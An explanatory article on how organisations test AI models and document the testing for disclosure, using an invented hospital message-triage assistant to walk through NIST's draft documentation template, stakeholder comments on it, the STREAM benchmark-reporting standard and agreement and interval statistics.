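# Documenting the Testing, Evaluation and Monitoring of AI Model Risks for Disclosure

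## What are these records, and who needs them?

An organisation that trains or uses an artificial intelligence (AI) model usually keeps some records of how it tested the model, what the tests showed, how the model has behaved since release, and where any parts it bought or downloaded came from. It keeps some of these records internal and shares others with customers, regulators, auditors or the public, in contract annexes, regulatory files or web pages. Outsiders can seldom test a model as thoroughly as its maker can, so these records are often the best evidence they have when deciding whether to buy the model, permit it or act on its output.

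Much of the vocabulary comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body that develops measurement methods and technical guidance. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. A test can show how often a model makes a certain mistake, but the consequences depend on where the model is used and who relies on its answers.

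### A hospital group and its messages

In an invented example, a hospital group's patients write to their clinics through an online portal. Most want a repeat prescription or a new appointment, but occasionally someone describes chest pain. Nurses read the messages in the order they arrive. A software firm offers the group an assistant that marks each message urgent or not urgent, so nurses can open the urgent ones first. To build it, the firm downloaded a language model that another company offers to anyone and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on messages that nurses elsewhere had already sorted. If the assistant wrongly marks a message urgent, a nurse loses a minute, but if it wrongly marks one not urgent, a sick person may wait until the next day.

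A model, in the strict sense, consists of an architecture (the layout of the calculations) and parameters (the numbers set by training). *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft, uses this definition, which excludes even the filters that developers ship with a model. A system is the model together with everything around it. The hospital's system includes the portal, a rule that sends any message with certain words straight to a nurse, the screen that shows the labels, and the nurses' procedure. Even if the model labels every message correctly, a fault in the portal could cut off the last lines of long messages, and testing the model alone would not reveal that fault.

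The developer trains or modifies a model, and the deployer puts it to use. One organisation can do both, as the hospital group would if its own staff did the fine-tuning. This example has two developers, the company that made the downloadable model and the firm that adapted it, and one deployer. NIST warns that deployers may not notice that their use carries risks the original developer never considered, and that the two may measure risk differently. The firm might measure the share of all messages that the assistant labels correctly, while the hospital needs to know how many urgent ones it misses.

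At the first sales meeting, each party knows something different about the assistant. The company behind the downloadable model knows what text it trained on and which tests it ran, and it has published a short description with the files. It does not know that the hospital exists. The firm knows its fine-tuning data and its own test results, but it knows little about the original model beyond that description, and all it knows about the hospital's patients is what it learned at the meeting. The hospital group knows who writes to it, in which languages, how many nurses work on a Sunday, and what happens to a message that nobody opens before Monday. It knows almost nothing about how the model was built. Patients know what they wrote but may not know that software sorted it. This division of knowledge is typical. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), the outline of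 a future standard, describes model developers who have deep technical insight but rarely learn how end users will apply the model, and end users who know their own needs but lack that insight.

### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST defines each term separately, though people in the field often use the acronym as if it named a single activity.

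Evaluation is the broadest term. It covers any attempt to find out whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria, as long as the evaluators have defined and written down both the criteria and the method. The hospital group evaluates when it compares several vendors' assistants and picks one.

Testing is the strictest form of evaluation and uses a fixed, repeatable procedure to measure a particular characteristic. The firm tests the assistant when it runs a thousand sorted messages through it and counts how many labels match the nurses'. Sending many messages at once to see whether the assistant keeps up is also testing. Interviewing nurses about whether they trust the labels is evaluation, but not testing.

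Verification means checking a system against its specification. Suppose the contract requires the assistant to label each message within two seconds and to catch at least 95% of the urgent messages in an agreed set. The firm verifies the assistant by showing that it meets both conditions.

Validation checks whether the assistant suits its intended use. The hospital group might run it unseen alongside the nurses for a month, on its own patients' messages, and work out whether the urgent ones would have reached a nurse sooner. NIST points out that validation requires knowledge of the setting and the user's requirements, while verification does not. The firm therefore needs the hospital's help to validate the assistant, though it can verify it alone. An assistant can pass verification and still fail validation. This could happen if the agreed test set came from adult clinics, but a third of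 the hospital's messages come from parents writing about their children.

Not everyone uses the words this way, and "validation" causes the worst confusion. Engineers who train models commonly use it for a step in training, in which they compare versions of a model on data they have set aside and keep the best one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, acknowledged in draft guidance on devices that contain AI that the AI community applies the word to data curation and model tuning, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The FDA uses it to mean confirming that a product consistently meets the requirements for its intended use. According to RAPS, a society of regulatory affairs professionals, the agency advised manufacturers not to use the word for training and tuning in their submissions. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the final guidance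 had not yet been issued. If a firm says it "validated" its assistant on ten thousand messages, a purchaser should therefore ask which sense it means. In the engineers' sense, those messages helped to shape the model, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how it will handle new ones.

There is also disagreement about what the four terms cover. In *AI Red Teaming*, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, insists that AI TEVV is part of software TEVV, despite differences in the tools. Hugging Face (2025), which runs the largest public collection of downloadable models, told NIST that AI evaluation is broader than TEVV and includes benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models), exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. Some of this disagreement is about labels, since NIST already treats evaluation as the broadest term and counts interviews and benchmarks as evaluation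 methods. The disagreement with CISA is more substantive because ordinary software testing relies on checking a program's parts separately. NIST considers that approach often hard to apply to AI systems, whose models can behave unpredictably once they are joined to other components.

NIST has not settled its own usage. In August 2026 it published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for designing tailored assessments, and listed the definitions of the four terms first among the points for comment. A search for "AI" can also now miss relevant US federal documents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that an executive order of September 2026 told agencies to write "superintelligence" or "SI" instead. NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* now applies the abbreviation to work that goes back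 to automated fingerprint identification in the 1960s, so a federal page about evaluating "SI" may well be about ordinary software.

### Internal records, disclosed documents and the people who read them

The firm's internal record of a test holds every message with the label the assistant gave it, the runs that failed, the settings, and the notes from the meeting where someone decided the results were good enough. A disclosed document is a selection from such material, written for someone outside the firm. Some disclosed documents are public, while others go only to business partners or government bodies. The firm might keep the individual messages to itself because they contain patients' words, give the hospital group a breakdown of errors by message type under a confidentiality agreement, and put a single page on its website.

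*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) recommends that developers publish much of what they document, including how they chose their safeguards and which options they rejected. It allows them to leave details such as security weaknesses out of the public version, especially if auditors can still see those details.

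What belongs in the selection depends on the decision that the reader has to make. A stakeholder is anyone who decides on the basis of the records or whom the model affects. In the hospital case the main ones are these:

| Stakeholder | Decision | What the records need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital group's purchasing staff | Whether to buy | Whether the test messages resemble those of its own patients |
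| Regulator | Whether to approve | Whether the evidence supports the use that the firm has stated |
| Insurer | Whether to insure, and at what price | How often the assistant misses an urgent message, and what a miss leads to |
| Auditor | Whether to confirm the firm's account | Whether the internal record bears out the disclosed one |
| Patient whose message waited too long | Whether to contest what happened | Which label the message got, and whether a person looked at it |
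| Nurse | Whether to rely on a label | Which kinds of message the assistant tends to get wrong |

The purchaser's position is the most common in business, because companies increasingly get AI inside products that someone else has tested. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) proposes four questions to settle before relying on any evaluation: what its designers wanted to learn, why they chose those measurements, which assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what they left untested. Marks, a risk consultant, argues from professional experience and offers no data, but the questions fit the hospital well. The hospital couldn't answer any of them from a high score on a public benchmark of medical knowledge, because its nurses need a tool that sorts messages.

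Patients are the easiest to forget. They never operate the assistant, but NIST cautions that the people an AI system may harm are not always its direct users. Yet when NIST invited comments from users of evaluation reports, its examples were business decision-makers, procurement specialists, researchers and technical staff, who all read such reports as part of their job. A patient who wants to contest a delay lacks their training and needs facts about one message on one day, which a report on average performance does not contain.

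### Datasheets, model cards, system cards and the NIST framework

Today's forms of disclosure began with documentation for datasets. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with an account of why and how its makers assembled it, like the datasheets that accompany electronic components. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues applied the idea to models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they posted later that year and presented in January 2019. A model card is a structured document that describes a model, its intended use and its test results. Mitchell and colleagues wanted the results broken down by group, such as age or skin type, because a good average can hide poor results for one group.

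A model card of a page or two worked well for a model with one job, but less well for the general-purpose models that followed, which can write code, answer medical questions and help someone commit a crime. Developers of these models began to publish longer reports called system cards. OpenAI published one for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and another for its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 card described outside experts' attempts to provoke harmful behaviour and the measures OpenAI took in response. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, now publish system cards with major releases. These cover tests of the model's capabilities and risks, and the safeguards around it. The hospital's software firm would more likely write a model card.

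The voluntary NIST framework, published in January 2023, concerns the internal work that gives an organisation something to report in a card. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides this work into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, an inventory of the organisation's AI systems, and plans for retiring them; for the hospital group it would include naming the person who can switch the assistant off. Map establishes the context, including the purpose, users, setting and possible harms, and leads to a first decision on whether to go ahead. Measure covers choosing metrics, testing before deployment and regularly afterwards, and recording any risks the organisation cannot measure. Manage covers deciding which risks to tackle first and which to avoid, reduce or accept.

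NIST does not intend the functions as a checklist or a fixed sequence, but 15 of the 18 subcategories under Map call for some kind of documentation. One of these concerns risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is prepared to bear, which NIST leaves each organisation to set. Two hospital groups could therefore both follow the framework, read the same test results and reach opposite decisions about the assistant. An outsider can understand why they differed only if each group has recorded its risk tolerance.

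NIST is revising the framework. The online edition (NIST, 2023) now carries a notice that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile, an adaptation of the framework to a particular setting or technology, for generative AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), as this profile is titled, covers models that produce text, images and other content, and defines twelve risks that such models create or make worse. One is confabulation, the confident production of false content. In NIST's example, a false summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. The hospital's assistant has little room to confabulate because it returns only one of two labels, although the label can still be wrong. Another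 risk, "value chain and component integration", applies to the assistant directly. This risk covers upstream components that a product's makers have built in without a traceable record, and poor vetting of suppliers. Either can leave those further down the chain unable to find out what they are using or who is accountable for it. The hospital group is buying from a firm that relies on a downloaded model, and the group has no contract with the company that trained it.

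## What should a model's documentation contain?

Researchers, companies and the websites that host models have published many documentation templates since Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards. According to NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), an early sketch of a future standard, these templates are "not clearly aligned". A buyer comparing two vendors may find test results under different headings, or in only one of the two documents.

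NIST is trying to establish a common list. In July 2026 it released NIST AI 300-1, the draft in which Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as architecture and parameters only. The draft has one template for datasets and one for models, both intended for public documents. It covers every kind of AI model, including those the public cannot obtain, so the hospital's software firm could use it even if only paying customers get the assistant.

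### Eight fields, one of them required

The model template has eight top-level fields. Amironesei and Dunietz label each as required, recommended or optional, once in a base template for all contexts and again in a more detailed "default profile" that they expect to suit many organisations.

| Field | What goes in it | Base template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifying descriptors | Name, version, developer and other details that show which model this is | Required | Required |
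| 2. Intended use | Tasks and settings the developer had in mind, and unsuitable uses | Optional | Recommended |
| 3. Usage rights and restrictions | Licence, payments, rights holders | Optional | Required if outsiders can get the model under specific terms, otherwise recommended |
| 4. Design | Architecture, expected inputs and outputs | Optional | Recommended |
| 5. Training | Training data and procedure | Optional | Recommended |
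| 6. Evaluation | Evidence of quality and fitness for use, including analyses of risk | Optional | Recommended |
| 7. Maintenance and monitoring | Who watches and updates the model after release, and how | Optional | Recommended |
| 8. Governance | Policies and frameworks the developer followed | Recommended | Recommended |

The base template thus recommends that a developer describe its policies, but not its test results.

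The wording follows the conventions of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations. "Shall" marks a requirement, and a document that breaks it does not conform. "Should" marks advice, and "may" marks something optional. The base template uses "may provide" for evidence about how well a model works, so developers do not have to include any. The draft is voluntary, so even "shall" binds only firms that claim to conform. If such a firm omits a required field, its claim is invalid.

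The base template requires the first field and also has rules about where information goes. Any field included in the document must contain what its description calls for and nothing irrelevant. Information that matches a field must appear in that field, or the field must point to it. A firm may omit its test results, but if it includes them, it cannot put them only in a paragraph about the product's benefits. These rules make documents easier to compare, but they don't affect how many results firms disclose.

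The base template requires only one field, which must let a reader work out whether a given model is the one the document describes. For the hospital's assistant, a name and a version number would probably be enough. The default profile adds a brief description, an identifier for the version of the document itself and, since the hospital group would get the assistant under a contract, the licence terms. It also requires a retirement date if the firm has set one, and any credits the licence requires. The firm could supply all of this without mentioning any tests.

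NIST's September 2025 outline advised developers to provide every field. The 2026 draft made one of the eight fields a requirement, kept governance as a recommendation and made the other six optional in the base template. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that the base template has to work everywhere and that profiles can be stricter. But the draft lists more possible entries than the outline did. It has nine subfields on maintenance and monitoring, up from five, and adds one for evaluation by outside parties.

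Many models now lack even one line of documentation. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, counted 2,305,649 models on Hugging Face in December 2025 and found that 753,881 of them, about a third, had no documentation file. Fourteen of the existing files contained a model's parameters, apparently uploaded by mistake, instead of text.

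Bajcsy and Keyrouz want to keep NIST's templates current by regularly comparing them with the documents that developers actually write, especially those for popular models. This would be quicker than holding workshops, but they use "best practices" to mean common ones. If most developers leave out the weaknesses their tests revealed, the updated templates could come to omit them too. It is also unclear whether popular models have the fullest documents. In a sample of sixteen, Bajcsy and Keyrouz saw no link between how elaborate a document's headings were and how often people had downloaded the model. This finding is only suggestive, because they judged it by eye and headings are a poor guide to content.

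### How profiles add to the template

A profile adapts the template to a particular setting, such as medicine, a type of model, a level of risk or a country with its own rules. Anyone may write one. A profile can add fields, divide existing fields into subfields, and make optional fields recommended or required, always or under stated conditions, but it cannot relax anything in the base template. In Amironesei and Dunietz's example, a profile for medical datasets would probably require a privacy policy, while one for astronomical images would probably leave it optional.

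Requiring a field does not make any of its subfields mandatory. If a profile for hospitals required only "Evaluation", a firm could satisfy it with one benchmark score. The firm would have to disclose which urgent messages the assistant misses only if the profile explicitly required the subfield on performance limitations.

Anyone who claims that a document conforms must state whether it conforms to the base template or to a particular profile. A vendor's statement that its documentation "conforms to NIST AI 300-1" is therefore incomplete, and a purchaser should ask which one the vendor means. The purchaser should also check the recommended fields, because a document can leave all of them empty and still conform. Certification schemes may treat recommendations as requirements, and the hospital group could do the same in its contract.

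Some businesses support profiles. The Partnership on AI, which works on responsible AI, held a listening session with NIST and its own committee of businesses. *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (Partnership on AI, 2026) describes support for shared basic fields, with profiles for sectors such as finance and healthcare. Participants also suggested plain-language examples, mock templates and trials with companies outside the technology sector. The July draft contains no completed example, though NIST asked reviewers whether it should add some.

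### The fields on evaluation and monitoring

The subfields that matter most to someone judging risk are in fields 6 and 7. In the default profile they have these designations:

| Subfield | What goes in it | Designation |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Evaluation methodology | How the developer tested the model, which methods were automated and which used people, and on what data | Recommended |
| 6.2 Third-party evaluation | Who outside the developer tested the model, for what, and with what access | Optional |
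| 6.3 Quantitative and qualitative analyses | Performance overall and broken down, for instance by group | Optional |
| 6.4 Performance limitations | Weaknesses that the tests revealed | Recommended if users might not notice them, otherwise optional |
| 6.5 Evaluation metrics and results | What the developer measured and the scores | Recommended |
| 6.6 Risk and impact analyses | Known vulnerabilities, risks and effects, with evidence | Recommended if someone has publicly traced harm to this model or a similar one, otherwise optional |
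| 7.1 Monitoring mechanisms | How the model's owner checks performance after release, including for drift (change over time in inputs or performance) | Recommended |
| 7.2 Update mechanisms | How the developer retrains the model | Optional |
| 7.3 Change log | Changes since deployment | Optional |
| 7.4 Maintainer | Who is responsible for upkeep | Optional |
| 7.5 Post-deployment reports | How the model has performed in use | Optional |
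| 7.6 Incident reports | Incidents involving the model, and how they ended | Recommended if the model was already in use, otherwise optional |
| 7.7 Versioning policy | How the developer tracks changes | Recommended |
| 7.8 Decommissioning procedures | How the developer would take the model out of service safely | Recommended if the developer will run the model itself, otherwise optional |
| 7.9 Deprecation policy | When and how support ends | Recommended if the developer plans continuing support, otherwise optional |

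Some of these conditions favour a developer that has looked less hard for problems. Subfield 6.4 becomes a recommendation only once tests have revealed a weakness. For example, if the assistant misses many urgent messages about children, the firm should report this only if it has run a test that shows it. Subfield 6.6 has a similar gap, since a new kind of product may have no public record of harm because nobody has used it yet.

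The breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues considered essential to a model card is optional here, as are confidence intervals and other measures of a score's reliability. To judge a test, a reader needs far more detail than this list covers.

Amironesei and Dunietz are stricter about datasets than about models. Under their default dataset profile, if a dataset has a defined purpose, the provider must describe how it checked that the data suit that purpose. The provider must also analyse the risks if someone has publicly traced harm to that dataset or a similar one. For a model with the same kind of public record, they only recommend this analysis. They do not explain the difference, and it is hard to justify for a product like the hospital's assistant, because the nurses rely on the model's labels and never see the data behind them.

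### The hospital assistant's entries

Suppose the firm follows the default profile and fills in the fields on identification, intended use and limitations. The details below are invented, and the designations are those that apply to this case.

| Subfield | Designation | The firm's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Identifier | Recommended | Message Urgency Classifier |
| 1.2 Description | Required | Reads one patient message in English and returns "urgent" or "not urgent" |
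| 1.3.1 Developer | Recommended | The firm's name |
| 1.5 Point of contact | Recommended | An address for questions and reports of errors |
| 1.6.1 and 1.6.3 Version and release date | Recommended | Version 2.1, 3 March 2026 |
| 1.11 Lineage | Optional | Fine-tuned from a downloadable language model (name, version and source given) on messages that nurses had sorted |
| 1.12 Documentation version | Required | Second edition, which corrects the release date |
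| 2.1 Intended task | Recommended | Ordering a queue of messages so that nurses open the urgent ones first |
| 2.3 Intended stakeholders | Optional | Nurses who use the labels, and patients whose messages they sort |
| 2.5 Limitations | Recommended | All training and test messages came from adult clinics. Performance on messages about children is unknown. The model reads only the first 600 words of a message. |
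| 2.7 Out-of-scope use | Optional | Closing or answering a message that no nurse has read |

The limitations entry is useful because the hospital group can act on it. If a third of its messages concern children, the group can ask for another test or keep those messages out of the assistant's queue. It could not act on an entry that said only "the model may make mistakes", though that would probably fit the template too. Subfield 2.5 is recommended here because the firm can expect a hospital to try the assistant on children's messages. Unlike subfield 6.4, subfield 2.5 does not depend on test results, so the firm can use it to disclose that it has not run a test.

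Amironesei and Dunietz point out that stating an unsuitable use can itself reduce risk, because it may stop someone from trying that use inadvertently. For example, a hospital short of nurses might let the software close every message marked "not urgent". The entry on out-of-scope use warns against this, but the firm could omit that entry and still conform.

The line on lineage, meaning the earlier models this one derives from, is also optional. Without it, the hospital group might not learn that the firm's product is built on another company's model.

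### Models without their systems

None of the fields above covers the rule that sends messages containing certain words straight to a nurse, because the rule belongs to the system and NIST AI 300-1 covers only models and datasets.

NIST's original topic potentially included systems as well as models, and NIST acknowledged "substantial interest" in documenting systems. In the 2025 outline it left them out because a system involves many more choices, such as how several models interact and what each customer wants from them, and because researchers and companies had less experience documenting systems. The 2026 draft leaves out even a guardrail classifier, a second model that screens the first one's output. Amironesei and Dunietz say they found no principled way to include some components without including the whole system, and they invited reviewers to propose one.

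The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil-society group, had already objected to the outline. According to *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, CADE's summary of CDT's comments, the group argued that many of AI's most significant risks come from the way components interact. CDT had also found several research frameworks for documenting systems, and wanted NIST to acknowledge the subject's importance and commit to it as future work. The July draft leaves systems "to future work", but it sets no date and still describes documenting them as less mature.

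The hospital case shows why CDT is worried. Suppose the model alone misses eight of every hundred urgent messages, and the word rule catches five of those eight. The model's document would report eight misses, but only three messages would go unnoticed. If the portal also cuts off the ends of long messages, more than three would go unnoticed, and the model's document would still be correct. Either way, the hospital group could not learn from that document alone how many urgent messages will go unnoticed.

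This makes a strong case that purchasers need system documentation, but it doesn't show that NIST could standardise it now. Frontier developers have described filters and other safeguards in system cards since 2022, so the practice exists, but a standard also needs some agreement about what to include. A few companies' reports, each with its own layout, are a weak basis for a standard.

The draft allows a partial remedy, because a document may contain extra top-level fields and a profile may require them. A healthcare profile could therefore require a list of the filters around a model, and test results with the filters on and with them off. Amironesei and Dunietz expect much of their guidance to apply to such components, with some adaptation.

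On other points, the draft partly matches CDT's position. CDT wanted developers to distinguish the data they use for initial training, fine-tuning and evaluation, and the default profile now recommends a separate entry for each use of a dataset. CDT thought the outline gave governance too little space, and governance is now one of only two fields in the base template that are not optional. CDT also asked for disclosure of any overlap between training and test data, which can inflate a score, but no subfield in the draft mentions such overlap.

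### What industry wanted

Business groups mostly feared that the template would reveal too much. BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, argued in its *Business Software Alliance Comments* (2025) that the outline treated all information as suitable for everyone. It proposed tiers instead, with broad access for regulators, technical detail for companies that build on a model, and a plain overview for the public. It particularly objected to publishing details of how developers select, clean and label data, which it considered commercially sensitive and of little use to ordinary readers.

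That last claim is too broad. The hospital group would probably read the public document before signing any confidentiality agreement, and it would want to know whether nurses or temporary workers without medical training had sorted the training messages. BSA's point about tiers is stronger. NIST expects public documents to contain less than those for customers and regulators, but its draft has templates only for the public ones.

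The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) liked the flexibility of the model template but wanted less prescriptive language. It asked NIST to drop the type of algorithm, the number of parameters, and the hyperparameters (settings a developer chooses for training). It also warned that detailed accounts of training data could breach licences and expose companies to lawsuits.

All three items remain in the July draft, but a developer may omit any of them. If a developer cannot disclose a dataset, the default profile advises it to describe the characteristics readers are likely to need, as far as this fits the provider's objectives. This gives companies much of what they asked for, but it also lets the developer, which has the most reason to keep the data private, decide what readers need.

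### From draft to international standard

NIST AI 300-1 is the first draft standard from NIST's Zero Drafts pilot project, announced in March 2025. Standards bodies usually start from a short proposal and negotiate the text among experts, which can take years. NIST instead gathers comments from anyone, writes a nearly complete text and then hands it to a standards body. Dunietz, in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, attributes the project to the difficulty of meeting an urgent need for some standards while drawing on expertise from a very wide range of people.

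NIST offered four topics and chose two, documentation and TEVV. For each it publishes an outline, collects comments, releases a draft and revises it. NIST took comments on the documentation outline until 17 October 2025 and on the draft until 16 September 2026. It described the next version as "possibly final", and there was no sign of it by early December 2026. NIST may still use late comments in its contributions to the later standards process, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). The new version may have "SI" in its title, since NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the US medical research agency, confirms that the renaming order covers official documents.

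Once NIST has finished, it will submit the text to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. INCITS/AI would then have to propose it as a project to SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI, and SC 42 would have to accept it. Both steps are uncertain. If both happen, delegates from many countries will negotiate the text, and they could change the fields, the designations or the decision to leave out systems. NIST expects to be a major contributor, but only one of many, and it does not plan to maintain its own version afterwards.

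## What must be reported about a test so that a reader can judge the result?

Under NIST's draft template, the hospital's software firm could report that the assistant classified 93% of the test messages correctly and give no other details. Even if the figure were accurate, the hospital group would not know how many messages the firm used, who decided which of them were urgent, or whether the firm tested the version it is selling.

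### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives a much fuller list of what a reader needs. It proposes a standard for how developers' public reports, such as system cards, should present the results of benchmark tests of whether an AI model could help someone make or use chemical or biological weapons.

The team started from a checklist that one of its members had written for analysing such reports. Three lead authors expanded it independently, merged their versions and revised the result after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, academia and frontier AI companies. Five people also applied a late draft to two published reports, which helped the team find criteria that readers might interpret differently.

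STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories. The first five categories cover what the test measures, how its makers built and graded it, how the testers ran the model, how the model scored, and what to compare the score with. The sixth covers how the scores were used to judge risk. For each criterion, McCaslin and colleagues define a minimum, which earns half a point, and a fuller account, which earns a full point.

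The points rate the reporting, not the test. A report on a badly designed test can earn full marks if it gives readers enough detail to see the flaws. The details must be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human experts' scores that appear only in the benchmark's own paper.

McCaslin and colleagues called this version 1 and expected to update it. It was still the latest version when Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied it to three reports in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), and no successor seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Guidance for benchmarks in general is also at an early stage. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft with a part on analysing and reporting results.

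McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to other dangers, such as cyberattacks. Most of it also suits the hospital's assistant, although the danger there is a missed message rather than a deliberate attack.

### What the test measures

The construct is the concept or ability that a test is meant to measure. For a test of weapons-related abilities, STREAM requires the report to name the ability, the kind of person who might misuse it, and the kind of weapon. The equivalent for the firm would be to define "urgent" and describe the harm that results from missing an urgent case.

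What a score means depends on how "urgent" is defined. The firm might call a message urgent if a nurse should answer it the same day, while the hospital group might call it urgent only if the patient could deteriorate within hours. A high score under the first definition would not show how the assistant performs under the second. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, Japan and the United States, advises evaluators to write down a precise definition before the test and to state what it excludes.

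A sample question often explains a test better than a definition does. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included results from a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell whether these questions required a model to recall facts or to plan. For the hospital, an easy test message would be "I have crushing pain in my chest", and a hard one would be "I've felt a bit odd since I doubled my tablets on Sunday, no rush". The firm should print at least one message with its correct label and, for full marks under STREAM, state whether that message is typical of the set.

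STREAM also requires developers to explain what a score could show. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues describe a multiple-choice test that is easier than real laboratory work. They therefore treat a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills, but a score above 60% as only weak evidence that it has them. The report should state whether the developer set such a threshold before or after running the test. If the firm decided that 80% of urgent messages was good enough only after seeing a result of 80%, the hospital group learns nothing from the threshold.

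### The test messages and the answer key

A reader needs to know the number of test items, because 372 correct answers out of 400 and 13 out of 14 both round to 93%. If the firm used only some of the messages it had collected, the reader also needs to know how it chose them. A firm that left out long or confusing messages would get a better score from the same model.

The answer format can also change the result. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test contains questions about problems in laboratory experiments. For its report on o3, OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models with the format it recommends, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling.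 OpenAI disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, but a reader who saw the equal scores could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

Free-text answers need a grader. If people grade them, STREAM requires the report to state the graders' qualifications, their instructions and how often they agreed. If another model grades them, the report should name that model, describe its instructions and state whether anyone compared its grades with people's. This comparison is worthwhile because, as McCaslin and colleagues note, researchers have found that automated graders can favour answers from models in their own family.

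The hospital's assistant returns one of two labels, so a simple program can score its answers. The score then depends on how the nurses labelled the test messages. Suppose two nurses each labelled all 400 messages and marked 40 as urgent, and 28 of these messages were the same. They also agreed that 348 were not urgent, so they agreed on 376 messages, or 94%.

That sounds reassuring, but most messages are plainly not urgent and the nurses would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

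κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each nurse had marked a tenth of the messages at random, they would have agreed on 82% of them (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The nurses disagreed about 24 messages, nearly half of the 52 that at least one of them considered urgent.

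The firm should report what it did with those 24 cases. If it dropped them, it removed the hardest ones, so the hospital's real queue will be harder than the test.

### Version, safeguards and elicitation

Developers often keep changing a model after they test it. STREAM requires them to state exactly which version they tested, whether they released that version, and, if not, roughly how the two differ in ability. The firm's document describes version 2.1 of the assistant. If the firm measured the 93% on version 2.0 and then fine-tuned the model on new messages, the hospital group has no result for version 2.1.

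Safeguards can make a low score misleading. A model that refuses to answer questions about pathogens will score badly on a test about them, even if it knows the answers and a determined user could get round the refusals. McCaslin and colleagues therefore prefer results both with and without safeguards. Readers can't safely guess one from the other. In two of OpenAI's tests, its o1 model scored higher with safeguards than without. The hospital group likewise needs to know whether the firm left the word rule on during the test.

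Elicitation means the methods testers use to bring out a model's best performance. These include the prompts, tuning, any software the model may use, how much text it may produce and how many attempts it gets. The appropriate amount depends on the test's purpose. Someone trying to build a weapon can ask a question five times and keep the best reply, so testers may reasonably do the same. But a nurse sees only one label for each message, so if the firm scored the assistant on the best of five attempts, the score would be useless to the hospital.

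The firm also has to choose how confident the model must be before it marks a message urgent. A lower threshold would catch more urgent messages and produce more false alarms. The hospital group needs to know which threshold the firm used, and whether the firm tried several on the test messages and reported the best result.

### What the headline figure conceals

So far the hospital group knows that the assistant labelled 372 of 400 messages correctly. In the firm's internal record, the same results look like this:

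| Test messages | Correct labels | Share correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 372 of 400 | 93% | 90.1% to 95.1% |
| Not urgent | 340 of 360 | 94% | 92% to 96% |
| Urgent | 32 of 40 | 80% | 65% to 90% |
| Urgent, from patients over 75 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |

The assistant missed eight of the 40 urgent messages, or one in five. It also marked 20 routine messages urgent, so only 32 of the 52 messages it put at the front of the queue belonged there. These errors barely lower the headline figure because nine out of ten test messages were routine. A program that marked every message "not urgent" would score 90% without finding any of the urgent ones.

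The intervals in the last column show how much the luck of the draw could have affected each result. They use a formula known as the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share correct, n is the number of messages, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the urgent messages, p is 0.8 and n is 40, which gives 0.774 ± 0.121, or about 65% to 90%. If the firm repeated the test many times with fresh samples of similar messages, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the assistant's true rate. A simpler formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), fails when a model gets everything right. For a score of 40 out of 40, it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 91% to 100%.

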